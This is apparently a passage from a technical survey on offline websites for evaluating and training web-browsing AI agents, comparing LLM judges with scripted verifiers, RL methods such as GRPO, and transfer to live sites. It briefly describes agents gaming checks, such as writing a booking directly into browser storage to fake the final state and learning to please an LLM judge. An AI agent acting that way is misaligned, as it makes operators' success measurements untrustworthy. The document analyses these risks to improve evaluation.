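As mentioned earlier, WebJudge agreed with people 85% of the time when using the model o4-mini. WebVoyager's judge agreed with them 78.7% of the time using the same model. A version of WebJudge that selects screenshots with a small specialised model reached 87.0% agreement and needs only two calls to a large model per attempt.

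Agreement rates like these can make a judge seem better than it is. Human evaluators passed only 28% of the attempts by the agent Agent-E, so a judge that marked every attempt a failure would have agreed with them 72% of the time. Using GPT-4o, WebVoyager's judge agreed with them on 75.3% of the same attempts, which is only slightly better, while WebJudge, with the same model, agreed on 86.0%.

It also matters whether a judge's errors are mostly in one direction. Human evaluators gave OpenAI's Operator agent a success rate of 61.3%, while WebJudge gave it 71.8% with GPT-4o and 58.3% with o4-mini. The two versions agreed with the human evaluators at similar rates for this agent (81.8% and 83.7%), but the GPT-4o version overestimated its success rate by 10.5 percentage points.

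### A verifier and a judge on the same test

*WebHarbor* scored its 306 test tasks with both scripted verifiers and an agent acting as judge, which allows a direct comparison. These are some of the results for agents that worked through the graphical interface:

| Agent | Verifier pass rate | Judge pass rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26.4% | 37.9% | 93.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.7% | 95.4% | 90.3% |
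| OpenWebRL-4B-SFT | 29.1% | 35.5% | 90.6% |
| WebHarbor-4B | 30.0% | 41.5% | 87.0% |

The judge gave a higher pass rate than the verifier in all 12 combinations of model and software that *WebHarbor* tested. Either the judge was too generous or the verifiers rejected valid solutions, and the agreement rate can't show which.

The choice of check changes the apparent results. WebHarbor-4B is OpenWebRL-4B-SFT trained further with reinforcement learning on *WebHarbor*'s sites. This training added 0.9 percentage points, or about three tasks, when the verifier scored the results, and 6 points when the judge did. The training rewards came from another LLM judge, so the model may have become better at producing results that LLM judges score highly.

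In *WebHarbor*'s results table, the verifier passed only 86.7% of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, or 83.0% when the model used different software. This contradicts the paper's description of the test as saturated for the strongest models, with GPT-6 Astra above 95% "under both measures".

*WebHarbor* first ran five models on its candidate tasks and kept only those on which verifiers and an agent judge mostly agreed. This is a reasonable way to remove badly specified tasks, but it probably makes the agreement rates higher than they would be on a random set of tasks.

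The disagreement rates also leave out attempts for which one of the checks gave no verdict. GPT-4.1's two pass rates differ by 11.5 points, but the checks disagreed on only 6.5% of the attempts they both judged, so the two pass rates can't both cover exactly those attempts.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A pass or fail verdict gives little help to someone trying to improve an agent. In one WebStep task, an agent has to find a colleague's message and react with a fire emoji. One agent never found the message, and another found it but chose the wrong emoji. Both scored zero, although they need different kinds of training.

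Chung and colleagues designed WebStep's sites to record what each action means. The site draws every page from a model of its state, which includes the current filters, the open item and the information the agent has seen. When the agent clicks or types, the model updates this state and the site redraws the page. The log therefore records a series of clicks and keystrokes as one meaningful step, such as opening a code repository or creating an issue.

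The log allows two separate scores. Exploration succeeds if the last item the agent opened before its first attempt to complete the task was the right one. Execution is the success rate among attempts in which exploration succeeded:

| Agent | Exploration | Execution | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 47.3% | 75.0% | 35.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.3% | 78.6% | 34.4% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 49.2% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
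| Claude CUA | 91.0% | 93.7% | 85.3% |

Multiplying the first two scores gives roughly the third. For UI-TARS, $0.492 \times 0.739 \approx 0.364$. The actual rate is slightly higher because the agent completed a few tasks even though the last item it opened was not the right one. The three small agents have similar overall scores, but UI-TARS is better at finding items and GUI-Owl is better at completing the task once it has found them.

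To locate errors, Chung and colleagues compare a failed run with a successful run of the same task and find the last state the two runs share. If both agents continue from there but act differently, the failed agent may have taken a wrong branch. In other cases, the failed agent stops too early or continues when it should have stopped. The first wrong branch was most often a click on the wrong item's page, which made up 33% to 79% of such cases, depending on the agent.

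The last state shared by the failed and successful runs doesn't always identify the cause of the failure. After the runs separate, the failed agent could follow another good route for ten steps before making its mistake. The method also needs at least one successful run for comparison.

WebStep provides much more detail than hand-picked key nodes. In the hotel example, it would record that the third agent selected 20 May and later replaced it with 21 May. But researchers can get this record only by building the site around such a model from the start, so it isn't available for live websites or recordings.

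### Shortcuts and leaked answers

An agent can also produce the right answer without using the skill the task is meant to test. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer there. It never used the website's own search or filters. It succeeded on 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks and on 22 of 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks, including only about 3% of the hard Online-Mind2Web tasks.

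These answers weren't wrong, and a user might be happy with them, but a high score on such tasks is poor evidence that an agent can operate a complicated website. When Xue and colleagues compared agents on Online-Mind2Web, they gave each one a starting page and told it not to use Google.

Offline sites block outside search engines, but they can contain their own shortcuts, such as the giveaway product titles that *WebHarbor*'s builders remove. Agents may also have access to the data that a verifier relies on. *REAL* lets some agents control the browser at a low level, including by running their own JavaScript on the page. Because the site keeps its state in the same browser, such an agent could in principle write a reservation directly into local storage and produce the correct final state without using the booking form. Chae and colleagues avoid this by letting only the verifier use the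 library that reads the database, and only after the attempt has ended.

Vague tasks also cause false passes. Chae and colleagues compared VeriEnv with PAE, an earlier system that generates its own tasks and uses a model to judge the results. Some of PAE's tasks had several plausible answers. The judge could pass an agent that never reached the intended recipe, because the page contained something relevant. A more accurate judge wouldn't fully solve this, since the task doesn't define success.

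### Choosing a check for each task

The best check depends mainly on whether the researchers control the site and whether the task has one correct result:

| Task | Suitable check | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Booking, purchase or account change on a controllable site | Comparison of the initial and final data | Look for unwanted changes as well as the expected one |
| Question with one short answer | Comparison with a value taken from the site's data | Accept different formats, but compare numbers exactly |
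| Short task on a recorded site | Function that reads the state of the page | Use tasks with only one correct end state |
| Task on a live website | LLM judge that sees the important screenshots | Compare a sample of its verdicts with people's |
| Live task with steps that nobody can avoid | Key nodes in any order | Update them when the site changes |
| Written message or open-ended request | LLM judge with written criteria | Check recipients, dates and amounts separately |
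| Diagnosis of an agent's weaknesses | Log of meaningful states, as in WebStep | Build the log into the site from the start |

Using two checks takes more work than using one, but their disagreements show which attempts a person should review. *WebHarbor*'s verifier and judge disagreed on about 10% of GPT-6 Astra's 306 attempts, so a reviewer would have to read at most about 30 to settle every disagreement. Reviewing a small random sample of the other attempts would still be useful, because both checks can make the same mistake.

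## Training an agent on an offline site

Once researchers can reset a site and check whether a task succeeded, they can train an agent on it in three ways. In SFT, the model imitates stored trajectories. In stored-action RL, the model sees the pages from a stored trajectory, proposes an action for each page and gets a reward if that action matches the stored one. In whole-attempt RL, the model attempts the task on the running site and gets a reward if it succeeds.

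| Method | Pages the model practises on | What training reinforces | When the site has to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Pages from stored trajectories | The stored action | While collecting trajectories |
| Stored-action RL | Pages from stored trajectories | The model's own action, if it matches the stored one | While collecting trajectories |
| Whole-attempt RL | Pages that the model's own actions lead to | Every action in a successful attempt | Throughout training |

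### Learning to recover from mistakes

In the Lisbon task used earlier, the agent has to book the cheapest hotel with a pool and a rating of at least 4, which is Baixa. Suppose it opens Chiado instead, which is cheaper but rated only 3.8. On a running site, the agent can notice the rating, go back and open Baixa. If it does, the attempt earns the full reward, and training makes the decision to go back more likely.

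A stored trajectory usually lacks this detour, because the person or model that produced it went straight to Baixa. An agent trained on such trajectories can still open Chiado by mistake and reach a page unlike any it has practised on. Stored-action RL has the same gap, because a model that proposes a click on Chiado loses the reward for that step but sees Baixa's page in the next example, as if it had chosen correctly.

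How researchers select trajectories can widen the gap. Yang and colleagues kept only the shortest successful trajectory for each task in their SFT set. *WebFactory* gave the strong model that produced its trajectories extra information about the sites, which raised its success rate from 42.6% to 84.3% and cut the average run from 15.7 steps to 9.8. This makes the data cheaper and cleaner, but presumably leaves fewer detours to learn from. Kar and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting examples of agents recovering from mistakes as future work. SFT would then have to leave out the mistaken step, or the model would learn to imitate it along with the correction.

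In an example from Weblica, the trained agent recovered from two mistakes on a generated site for tracking pain. Its task was to search the list of medications and add a new one. It opened two wrong menus, closed them, found "Manage Medications" at the bottom of the screen and finished in 13 steps. An attempt like this would earn the same reward in training as one with no mistakes.

Some indirect evidence suggests that agents learn to use this freedom. When Kar and colleagues raised the step limit on live tasks from 15 to 30, their trained agent completed noticeably more tasks, while the untrained model barely improved. Extra steps help only if the agent does something useful with them, such as correcting an error. However, the agent was trained with both SFT and RL, so the comparison doesn't show which of them taught it to do this.

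### Scoring single actions in WebFactory

*WebFactory* uses stored-action RL. OpenAI's computer-use-preview model carries out the generated tasks on the ten offline sites, and the filters described earlier remove unreliable or incorrect runs. Each step of the remaining runs becomes a training example with a screenshot, the task, the earlier actions and the stored correct action. The 3-billion-parameter model being trained then writes five responses to each example.

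Each response earns a reward with two parts:

$$R = 0.2\,R_f + 0.8\,R_{\text{acc}}$$

The format reward $R_f$ is 1 if a program can read the response as a valid action, with the right kinds of values in the right places. The accuracy reward $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 0 if the type of action differs from the stored one, for example if the model scrolls where the stored action is a click. If the types match, $R_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 when the action also passes the rule for its type:

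| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Click | The point lies inside the box around the target element |
| Typing | The text has a Text F1 score of at least 0.5 against the stored text |
| Final answer | The answer has a Text F1 score of at least 0.5 against any accepted answer |
| Scroll | The direction matches |
| Drag | The start and end points are close enough to the stored ones |

The paper gives two versions of the click rule. In the main text, a click must land inside the box, while an appendix adds a tolerance of 140 pixels from the element's centre. This tolerance is generous if it lets clicks outside the box pass. The screenshots are at most 1,258 pixels wide, so 140 pixels is at least 11% of the width, and a circle of that radius around one hotel's "Book" button could include the next hotel's button.

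The Text F1 threshold is as loose for typing as it is for answers, where a wrong price can pass. If the stored text is "20 May", typing "21 May" scores exactly 0.5, which is enough for full marks. It is also unclear how training handles waits, which are common among the stored actions but missing from the paper's list of training actions.

### A group of five responses in GRPO

The RL method in *WebFactory* is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation. It uses the comparison within a group described at the start of the report, here with five responses to one page instead of five attempts at a task. (The paper's outline of the algorithm calls the five samples trajectories, but its reward formula scores one action at a time.)

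Suppose that an agent has filled in the search form on the hotel site, and the stored action is a click on the "Search" button. The model's five responses all have a valid format:

| Response | Reward | Normalised advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks "Search" | 1 | +1.22 |
| Clicks "Search" at a slightly different point | 1 | +1.22 |
| Presses Enter | 0.2 | −0.82 |
| Scrolls down | 0.2 | −0.82 |
| Clicks an advertisement | 0.2 | −0.82 |

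The mean reward is $(1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2)/5 = 0.52$, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(0.48)^2 + 3(-0.32)^2}{5}} \approx 0.392$$

The advantages are therefore $0.48/0.392 \approx 1.22$ for the two clicks on "Search" and $-0.32/0.392 \approx -0.82$ for the other responses.

Pressing Enter would probably have loaded the same results, but training discourages it just as much as clicking the advertisement, because the reward measures agreement with the strong model that produced the trajectory, including its habits. This does little harm if the agent only learns to prefer the button. It matters more on a site where the button is hard to find, or where the stored action was a poor choice. The filters check that a run passes the required key nodes, but they can miss a needless scroll between two nodes, which then becomes the "correct" action for that page.

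A controllable site might solve this problem. The trainer could restore the site to its state before the stored action, carry out each proposed action and accept any that leads to the same page and data. Pressing Enter would then receive full credit. But this would require a running site and many more resets, making the method much less simple.

Normalisation also means that the 0.2 format reward affects the advantages only when some responses are malformed. All five responses in the example have a valid format, so rewards of 1 and 0 would have given the same advantages. With rewards of 1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, the malformed response has an advantage of −0.92 and the three wrong but correctly formatted ones have −0.34, so the model learns to avoid malformed output more strongly than wrong answers in a valid format.

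GRPO then adjusts the model's probability of producing each token, a word or piece of a word, in the response. Let $\rho$ be the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the response. Leaving aside averaging, training tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and "clip" limits $\rho$ to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. If a token in the response "click Search" had a probability of 0.30, there is no further gain once the probability passes 0.36. For a token in a response with a negative advantage, there is no further gain below 0.24. These limits stop one group of responses from changing the model too much before it writes new ones. A small extra penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point.

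*WebFactory* didn't compare this reward with a simpler one for finishing the task, so the benefit of scoring each action separately is unknown. The clearest advantage is practical, since even a weak model that would almost never complete a whole task gets immediate feedback at every step.

### Rewarding whole attempts in Weblica and WebHarbor

Weblica and WebHarbor both use whole-attempt RL, with the following main settings:

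| Setting | Kar and colleagues (largest model) | *WebHarbor* |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 8 billion parameters, after SFT on 51,700 trajectories | 4 billion parameters, after SFT on 412 trajectories |
| Tasks | 10,000 on recorded sites and 10,000 on generated ones | 2,288 on 123 rebuilt sites |
| Attempts per task | 4 | 5 |
| Step limit | 25 | 50 |
| Attempts in each round of training | 1,024 | 240, after discarding uninformative groups |
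| Judge | GPT-4o, with criteria for each task | GPT-4.1 |

In *WebHarbor*, the agent sees the current screenshot and a text record of its earlier reasoning, actions and their results. After the agent finishes or runs out of steps, GPT-4.1 judges whether it succeeded, based on the final answer, the list of actions and three recent screenshots. The agent gets a reward only if GPT-4.1 judges the attempt successful and the agent's responses had a valid format.

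If two of the five attempts succeed, the advantages are again +1.22 and −0.82, but each number now applies to every action in the attempt. Training therefore reinforces any wrong click in a successful attempt, and discourages nine good actions along with the bad one in a failed attempt. This noise should partly average out over many attempts. Opening the wrong menu is presumably more common in failures than in successes, so on balance training discourages it. But Amazon AGI Lab warns that treating everything in a failed attempt as bad can suppress useful skills, such as finding the right page before making a mistake. It suggests giving partial credit for milestones, if the verifier can detect them.

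*WebHarbor* uses a form of GRPO from Yang and colleagues, who deliberately don't divide an attempt's training signal by its number of steps. Dividing would give each action in a 30-step success less weight than one in a 5-step success, which would weaken learning on tasks that need long attempts. But Amazon AGI Lab warns that long failures can dominate training, and recommends some normalisation.

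Kar and colleagues use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If two of five attempts succeeded, each success would get an advantage of +0.6 and each failure −0.4. Like *WebHarbor*, they keep only groups with both successes and failures, and they generate extra attempts to replace the discarded ones. Training ignores any attempt their judge labels a "website failure", which means the agent was making reasonable progress when a page stopped working. Such failures should be rarer on local sites, but a recording with a missing response can still cause one.

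The text record matters for long attempts. When Yang and colleagues trained an agent on live websites, removing its earlier reasoning from its input lowered success on Online-Mind2Web by 23.7 percentage points. Adding a second screenshot made little consistent difference. An agent that can't recall which menus it has tried is likely to try them again, so memory probably helps agents recover from mistakes on offline sites too.

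*WebHarbor* trains its agent with a GPT-4.1 reward instead of its own scripted verifiers so that the results can be compared with those of OpenWebRL, which used the same starting model, training method and reward on live websites. Any differences can then be attributed mainly to the sites and tasks. However, the experiment doesn't show how much an agent could gain from the verifiers' exact rewards, which are one of the main advantages of owning the site.

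### Why faster pages speed up training only modestly

Serving sites locally made each action in Weblica at least ten times as fast, but sped up training as a whole by only 30–40%.

The gap follows from how much of the time the browser took in the first place. Let $p$ be its share of the original training time. If browser actions become ten times as fast and nothing else changes, the new training time is

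$$1 - p + \frac{p}{10} = 1 - 0.9p$$

of the original. If "30–40%" means that training took that much less time, $p$ was between 33% and 44%. If it means that training got through 30–40% more attempts per hour, $p$ was between about 26% and 32%. Either way, more than half of the time went on something other than the browser, and even a browser with no delay at all would save only a few more percentage points.

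Kar and colleagues don't break down the remaining time, but the model has to read each screenshot and write its reasoning, the judge has to assess the attempt, and the training software has to update the model. Amazon AGI Lab reports that generating attempts often takes most of the time in large RL systems. A model generates tokens one at a time, so adding processors doesn't speed up a single attempt much, and a few very long attempts can leave the rest of the system idle.

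*MintAct*, which trains one agent for phones, desktops and websites, reports that interacting with these environments usually takes seconds and is much slower than running the model. Its system keeps collecting new attempts while another group of processors updates the model, so neither has to wait for the other. Some attempts therefore come from a slightly outdated version of the model, so the system regularly updates the version that collects them and discards the oldest attempts if too many build up. It also keeps the mix of environments fixed, since the fastest ones would otherwise supply most of the training data.

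A round of 1,024 attempts in Weblica takes about 28 minutes when everything runs on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Based on the reported speed-up, the same round would have taken roughly 36 to 47 minutes with the slower browser.

### Tasks that VeriEnv generates for itself

VeriEnv, Chae and colleagues' system for copying real websites, also generates about 50 tasks for each site and the programs that check them. It labels 40% of the tasks easy, 39% medium and 21% hard, based on how many actions a task takes, whether it changes anything on the site and whether it involves logging in.

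The agent then attempts the tasks, and the system fine-tunes it on the attempts that pass the check. The cycle can then repeat with new tasks. Chae and colleagues call this "self-evolving", although the tasks come from GPT-5.2 rather than the much smaller model being trained.

The method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the agent's own successful attempts, not RL, because it discards failed attempts instead of training on them. One advantage over imitating a stronger model is that a successful attempt can include a mistake the agent made and then corrected, so the data may contain recoveries from the kinds of error this agent makes.

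This filter creates a curriculum without a schedule that moves from easy to hard tasks. A task that the agent cannot yet complete contributes no trajectories until the agent has improved enough to succeed occasionally. However, the filter also gives more weight to tasks the agent already does well. If the agent makes four attempts at each task, a task with an 80% success rate supplies 3.2 successful trajectories on average, and one with a 10% success rate supplies 0.4. The easier task therefore has eight times the weight unless researchers limit the number of trajectories per task.

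Chae and colleagues also tested whether an agent could master one particular website. They used WebArena's sites as stand-ins for real services, copied them, and trained the agent only on the copies. The agent's performance rose over successive rounds in all three categories of site they report, and rose more than with PAE, the earlier system that relies on a model's judgement. They attribute the larger gain to their more reliable checks. But PAE also generates its tasks differently and works on the original sites, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the checks.

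### Choosing the difficulty and the sites

Because whole-attempt RL needs groups with mixed results, a task's difficulty determines how often it is useful. If an agent completes a task with probability $p$ and makes five independent attempts, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$$

| Success rate on the task | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10% |
| 10% | 41% |
| 30% | 83% |
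| 50% | 94% |
| 70% | 83% |
| 90% | 41% |

Amazon AGI Lab advises concentrating on tasks with a success rate of roughly 30–70%. Its system tracks recent results and changes the mix of tasks as the agent improves, since a task that was useful at the start may be too easy a week later. *MintAct* selects tasks once, before RL begins, favouring those with a success rate near 50%. It describes this selection for desktop, phone and tool-use tasks, but not for its 10,000 web tasks.

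A controllable site lets researchers adjust difficulty gradually. *WebFactory* can change the starting page, the number of filters, the number of pages an agent must visit and the step limit. For the Lisbon task, an early version could start on the list of hotels and ask only for a pool. Later versions could start on the home page, then add the minimum rating and the dates. Because the site itself stays the same, a sudden drop in success would suggest which addition caused it.

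Raising the step limit during training can serve as a curriculum by itself. Yang and colleagues first allowed 15 steps per attempt and later 30, and the resulting agent did better than agents trained with either limit throughout. Short attempts take less compute and may keep an inexperienced agent from wandering. However, the second stage also gave the agent extra training, which may account for some of the improvement.

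The sites need variety as well. When Kar and colleagues generated sites without specifying a subject and style, the sites came out with similar designs and content, so they drew from 1,160 subjects, such as aviation and yoga studios, and 961 visual styles. In tests by Chae and colleagues, agents generally did better when trained on more sites, up to the 97 available.

Kar and colleagues chose the skills that Weblica's generated sites should teach by having a model attempt the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, then using GPT-5.2 to extract the skills from its screenshots. The training tasks are different, but the sites target skills taken from a test set that the group later used to measure success. A good result on Online-Mind2Web is therefore slightly weaker evidence of general ability than one on a test that played no part in the design.

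### Signs of overfitting

Kar and colleagues held back 250 generated sites with 500 tasks for testing. Training raised their largest model's success rate on these tasks from 56.9% to 70.6%, so the model learned more than the layouts of particular sites. But the same coding agent built the training and test sites, so some of the gain could come from learning patterns in how that agent builds sites, such as where it tends to put a menu.

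*WebFactory* tested its agent on 100 tasks on the ten sites it had trained on. The agent completed 71.8% of the tasks that involved actions such as adding items to a basket, compared with 18.3% for the untrained model. This gain could have come from skill or from memorising the sites. GUI-R1-3B, an agent of the same size trained on human-annotated data, completed 68.2% of the same tasks. If *WebFactory*'s agent had mostly memorised the sites, it would probably have had a larger lead over an agent that hadn't trained on them.

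*WebHarbor* kept 30 of its 153 sites out of training and held back a fifth of the tasks on the others. A much higher score on the held-back tasks from familiar sites than on tasks from unfamiliar sites would suggest memorisation. The main results combine the two groups, so they don't show whether there was such a gap.

Training can also make an agent worse at tasks unlike those it trained on. OpenWebRL's agent, which trained mostly on live websites where logging in and changing data are rare, fell from 26.1% to 20.4% on 226 WebArena tasks after RL. The agent trained on *WebHarbor*'s sites started from the same model and rose to 28.8%. Training on live websites can therefore be too narrow as well, and a few tests outside the training distribution can reveal this.

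Overfitting to a judge is harder to see from the training reward, which keeps rising as the agent learns to satisfy the judge. The best safeguard is a second check that isn't used in training. *WebHarbor*'s verifier and judge measured different gains from training, which may be a sign of overfitting, especially since they agreed less often afterwards. Researchers who own the site can run such a verifier throughout training, and stop training or replace the judge if the reward keeps rising but the verified success rate doesn't.

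## Testing whether offline training helps on live websites

Agents complete more tasks on live websites after training on offline sites. Four of the projects described so far give live scores from before and after the training, and all four found a gain:

| Project | Live test | Before | After | Training between the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WebFactory* | 90 tasks on Amazon, Airbnb and Booking | 20.4% | 53.4% | Stored-action RL on ten offline sites |
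| Kar and colleagues | Average of three test sets | 24.8% | 35.6% | SFT, then RL on offline sites |
| *WebHarbor* | Online-Mind2Web | 47.0% | 70.4% | RL on offline sites |
| Zhang and colleagues | Online-Mind2Web | 23.0% | 28.7% | RL on 600 tasks from generated sites |

It is much less certain that offline sites train an agent as well as live websites do. Only *WebHarbor* has compared the two directly, and its two agents didn't take quite the same test.

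### Conditions for a fair test

Researchers need to test the same model on websites not used in the training, both before and after offline training, to find out whether it helps. To find out whether it works as well as live training, they also need a second agent trained from the same starting model with the same method, but on live websites.

Both agents should take the live test in the same period and through the same kind of browser, because a model's score can differ more between two tests than it improves with training. Zhang and colleagues measured UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate on Online-Mind2Web as 23.0% before they trained it, and training raised it by 5.7 percentage points. Kar and colleagues list a published score for the model without that training of 31.3%, which is 8.3 points above Zhang and colleagues' starting figure and comes from a test that allowed up to 100 steps.

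Researchers also need a rule for scoring tasks on which a website blocks the agent. Suppose two agents attempt the same 300 tasks. Websites block agent A on 60 of them, and it completes 144 of the other 240. They block agent B on 120, and it completes 117 of the other 180.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Count blocked tasks as failures | 48% | 39% |
| Leave out each agent's own blocked tasks | 60% | 65% |

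The choice of rule changes which agent looks better. The second rule can hide failures, although it seems fairer to an unlucky agent. An agent that wanders around a site sends more requests, so it is probably more likely to trigger a block, and the rule then removes a task the agent was failing anyway. When comparing two agents, it is safer to use only the tasks that both ran without interruption from site defences or crashes.

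### Live scores before and after offline training

*WebFactory* reports the largest gain. Its test has 30 tasks on each of three live platforms, and the 3-billion-parameter model went from 20.4% to 53.4%. The table of results has no margins of error, but the number of tasks is enough to estimate them. For a success rate $p$ on $n$ tasks, an approximate 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

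With $n = 90$, this gives 12% to 29% for the untrained model and 43% to 64% for the trained one. The gain is 33 points, with an interval of about 20 to 46, so luck in the choice of tasks can't explain it.

The interval accounts for the choice of tasks on these three platforms but not for the choice of platforms, which favours *WebFactory*. The agent had trained on offline shopping, short-term rental and hotel sites, the same types as Amazon, Airbnb and Booking. The test therefore shows transfer to new websites of types it had seen in training. Training might help much less on other types, such as government websites.

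The percentages are also a little odd. The trained agent's 51.2% on Airbnb would be 15.36 tasks out of 30, which isn't a whole number. All four models did best on Amazon, second best on Booking and worst on Airbnb, and no model's three scores differ by more than 4.5 points. With 30 tasks per platform, chance alone would typically spread a model's scores over 12 to 15 points. The scores may be averages over repeated runs or include partial credit for unfinished tasks. Either would make the intervals above only approximate.

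Kar and colleagues tested more broadly. They used Online-Mind2Web and two other sets of live tasks: DeepShop, which has 150 shopping tasks with several requirements each, and WebTailBench, which concentrates on less common kinds of task. They also trained models of three sizes. Every model improved on every live set:

| Model size | Live average before | Live average after | Live gain | Gain on held-out generated sites |
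|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 8.3% | 19.7% | 11.4 points | 20.1 points |
| 4 billion | 18.8% | 28.9% | 10.2 points | 12.6 points |
| 8 billion | 24.8% | 35.6% | 10.8 points | 13.7 points |

The largest model improved about four-fifths as much on live websites as on the 250 held-out generated sites described earlier. The smallest model improved little more than half as much on live websites as on the generated ones. This comparison is rough because the models started from different levels, but some of what they learned on generated sites evidently worked only there.

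These results meet most of the conditions for a before-and-after test. The group kept attempts that failed because of the website, so blocked tasks lowered the scores both before and after training. It repeated each experiment three times, and the standard deviations for the largest model's live scores were at most 1.7 points. These deviations probably come from repeated tests of one trained model, since the untrained models have them too. Results from a second training run could have differed by more.

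The choice of skills for the generated sites doesn't seem to have biased the result much either. Kar and colleagues took those skills from attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks, but the largest model gained about as much on DeepShop (10.1 points) and WebTailBench (11.7) as on Online-Mind2Web (10.6).

A more serious problem is that some of the training data probably came from live websites. The SFT trajectories came from a larger model's attempts at tasks in the InstaV3 collection, which covers live websites. Kar and colleagues discarded some attempts because of timeouts or changed task criteria, both typical problems on the live web. The 10.8-point gain therefore comes from SFT and offline RL together.

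They also trained each model with only one of the two stages and tested the results on Online-Mind2Web. Offline RL raised the scores of all three models even without SFT first. This is clear evidence that offline training transfers to live websites, because those models were trained only on recorded and generated sites.

Combining SFT and offline RL worked best at every model size. Kar and colleagues write that RL on top of SFT gave a larger improvement than SFT alone. If they mean that the RL stage added more than the SFT stage, offline RL contributed more than half of the total gain, or at least 5.3 points for the largest model. If they mean only that the two stages together beat SFT alone, RL's share could be smaller. SFT mattered most for the smaller models.

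*WebHarbor* allows a comparison between two models that differ only in offline RL. Its agent started as OpenWebRL-4B-SFT, the SFT model from Yang and colleagues, and was then trained only on rebuilt sites. Its score on Online-Mind2Web rose from 47.0% to 70.4%, but this gain is unreliable because the first figure comes from Yang and colleagues' paper and the second from *WebHarbor*'s own test.

A less prominent result in *WebHarbor* is much better evidence. On the 139 Online-Mind2Web tasks where all three agents had valid attempts, the agent trained on rebuilt sites beat the SFT model by 15.1 points, or 21 tasks.

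Because both agents attempted the same tasks, it is possible to check whether this could be luck. Let $b$ be the number of tasks that only the newly trained agent completed and $c$ the number that only the SFT model completed. If the training had made no difference, $b$ and $c$ should be similar, and the quantity

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

would rarely exceed 1.96. Here $b - c$ is 21. Even if the two agents had disagreed on 100 of the 139 tasks, $z$ would be 2.1, and with a more likely 50 disagreements it would be about 3.0.

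The gain on these shared tasks is about 8 points smaller than the gain in the main results table. The shared tasks may have been a different mix, but some of the larger gain probably came from comparing scores from two different tests.

All 123 sites in the agent's training set imitate websites used in Online-Mind2Web, so that benchmark doesn't test the agent on unfamiliar websites. *WebHarbor* left out the benchmark's original tasks, so the result does show that practice on copies helps with new tasks on live websites, many of which are the originals. WebVoyager is a better test of unfamiliar sites, because *WebHarbor* kept its copies of all 15 WebVoyager websites out of RL. However, the earlier SFT data came from a collection of tasks on popular websites and may have included some of the live originals.

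The evidence from Zhang and colleagues is weaker, mostly because the gain is smaller. A rise from 23.0% to 28.7% on 300 tasks is about 17 more successes. The interval for the gain runs from about −1 to 13 points, assuming one attempt per task and no information on which tasks each model completed. But the training set had only 600 tasks, and the score rose as Zhang and colleagues added more of them.

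### Offline sites or human demonstrations

*WebFactory* also compared its agent with GUI-R1-3B, the agent trained on human-annotated data. On the three live platforms, GUI-R1 completed 37.0% of the tasks, with an interval of 27% to 47%. This overlaps slightly with the interval of 43% to 64% for *WebFactory*'s agent, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference is unlikely to be chance. The interval for the difference is

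$$16.4 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.534 \times 0.466 + 0.370 \times 0.630}{90}} \approx 16.4 \pm 14.3$$

percentage points, or about 2 to 31. *WebFactory*'s agent was probably better on these platforms, but the lead could be anything from negligible to very large.

The lead is also hard to attribute to the source of the training data. *WebFactory* describes the two agents' data as equal in volume, but GUI-R1's examples came from a much larger set of environments. *WebFactory*'s agent was trained only on ten sites, most of them for shopping or booking, and was then tested on a shop and two accommodation sites. Human demonstrations from similar sites might have helped GUI-R1 just as much.

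Tests that resemble *WebFactory*'s sites less closely gave mixed results. On GUI-Act-Web, a set of web tasks with stored screens, *WebFactory*'s agent had a higher success rate (84.2% against 76.3%) but was less accurate at locating the right element (82.1% against 87.4%). On GUI-Odyssey, which involves moving between phone apps, the success rates were nearly the same, at 40.9% and 41.3%. If the source of the data gave an advantage, it should have appeared more consistently across these tests.

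The largest agent from Kar and colleagues doesn't clearly beat an agent trained on stored trajectories either. It averaged 35.6% on the same three live sets with one attempt per task, while MolmoWeb-8B, which learned by imitating a large collection of generated and human trajectories, averaged 42.4%.

Kar and colleagues emphasise a different comparison, in which their agent gets two attempts of 30 steps each and passes if either succeeds. This raises its average to 47.6%, with fewer total steps than MolmoWeb was allowed. But a user who asks an agent to find a flight needs to know which of two answers is right, and in this test the agent doesn't have to choose between them. MolmoWeb also had an advantage, because its evaluation allowed up to ten retries per attempt.

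### Offline sites or live websites

Published scores make live training look far better than offline training. On Online-Mind2Web, the 8-billion-parameter agent that Yang and colleagues trained on live websites completed 67.0% of the tasks, while Kar and colleagues' agent of the same size completed 39.2%.

Most of that gap can't be attributed to the training sites. Yang and colleagues started from a version of Qwen3-VL that writes out longer reasoning and scored 38.7% before any training, while the version Kar and colleagues used scored 28.6%. The live-trained agent's official scores also relied on a paid browser service that makes it possible to complete more of the tasks. The live-trained agent did gain more, 28.3 points against 10.6, but the different starting models and the browser service also contribute to that difference.

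*WebHarbor* comes much closer to a fair comparison. As described earlier, its agent, WebHarbor-4B, has the same starting model, training method and reward as Yang and colleagues' OpenWebRL-4B. WebHarbor-4B scored higher on both live test sets, but the training and testing differed in other ways too:

| | OpenWebRL-4B | WebHarbor-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training sites | 704 live websites | 123 rebuilt sites |
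| Training tasks | 2,102 | 2,288 |
| Step limit in training | 15, then 30 | 50 |
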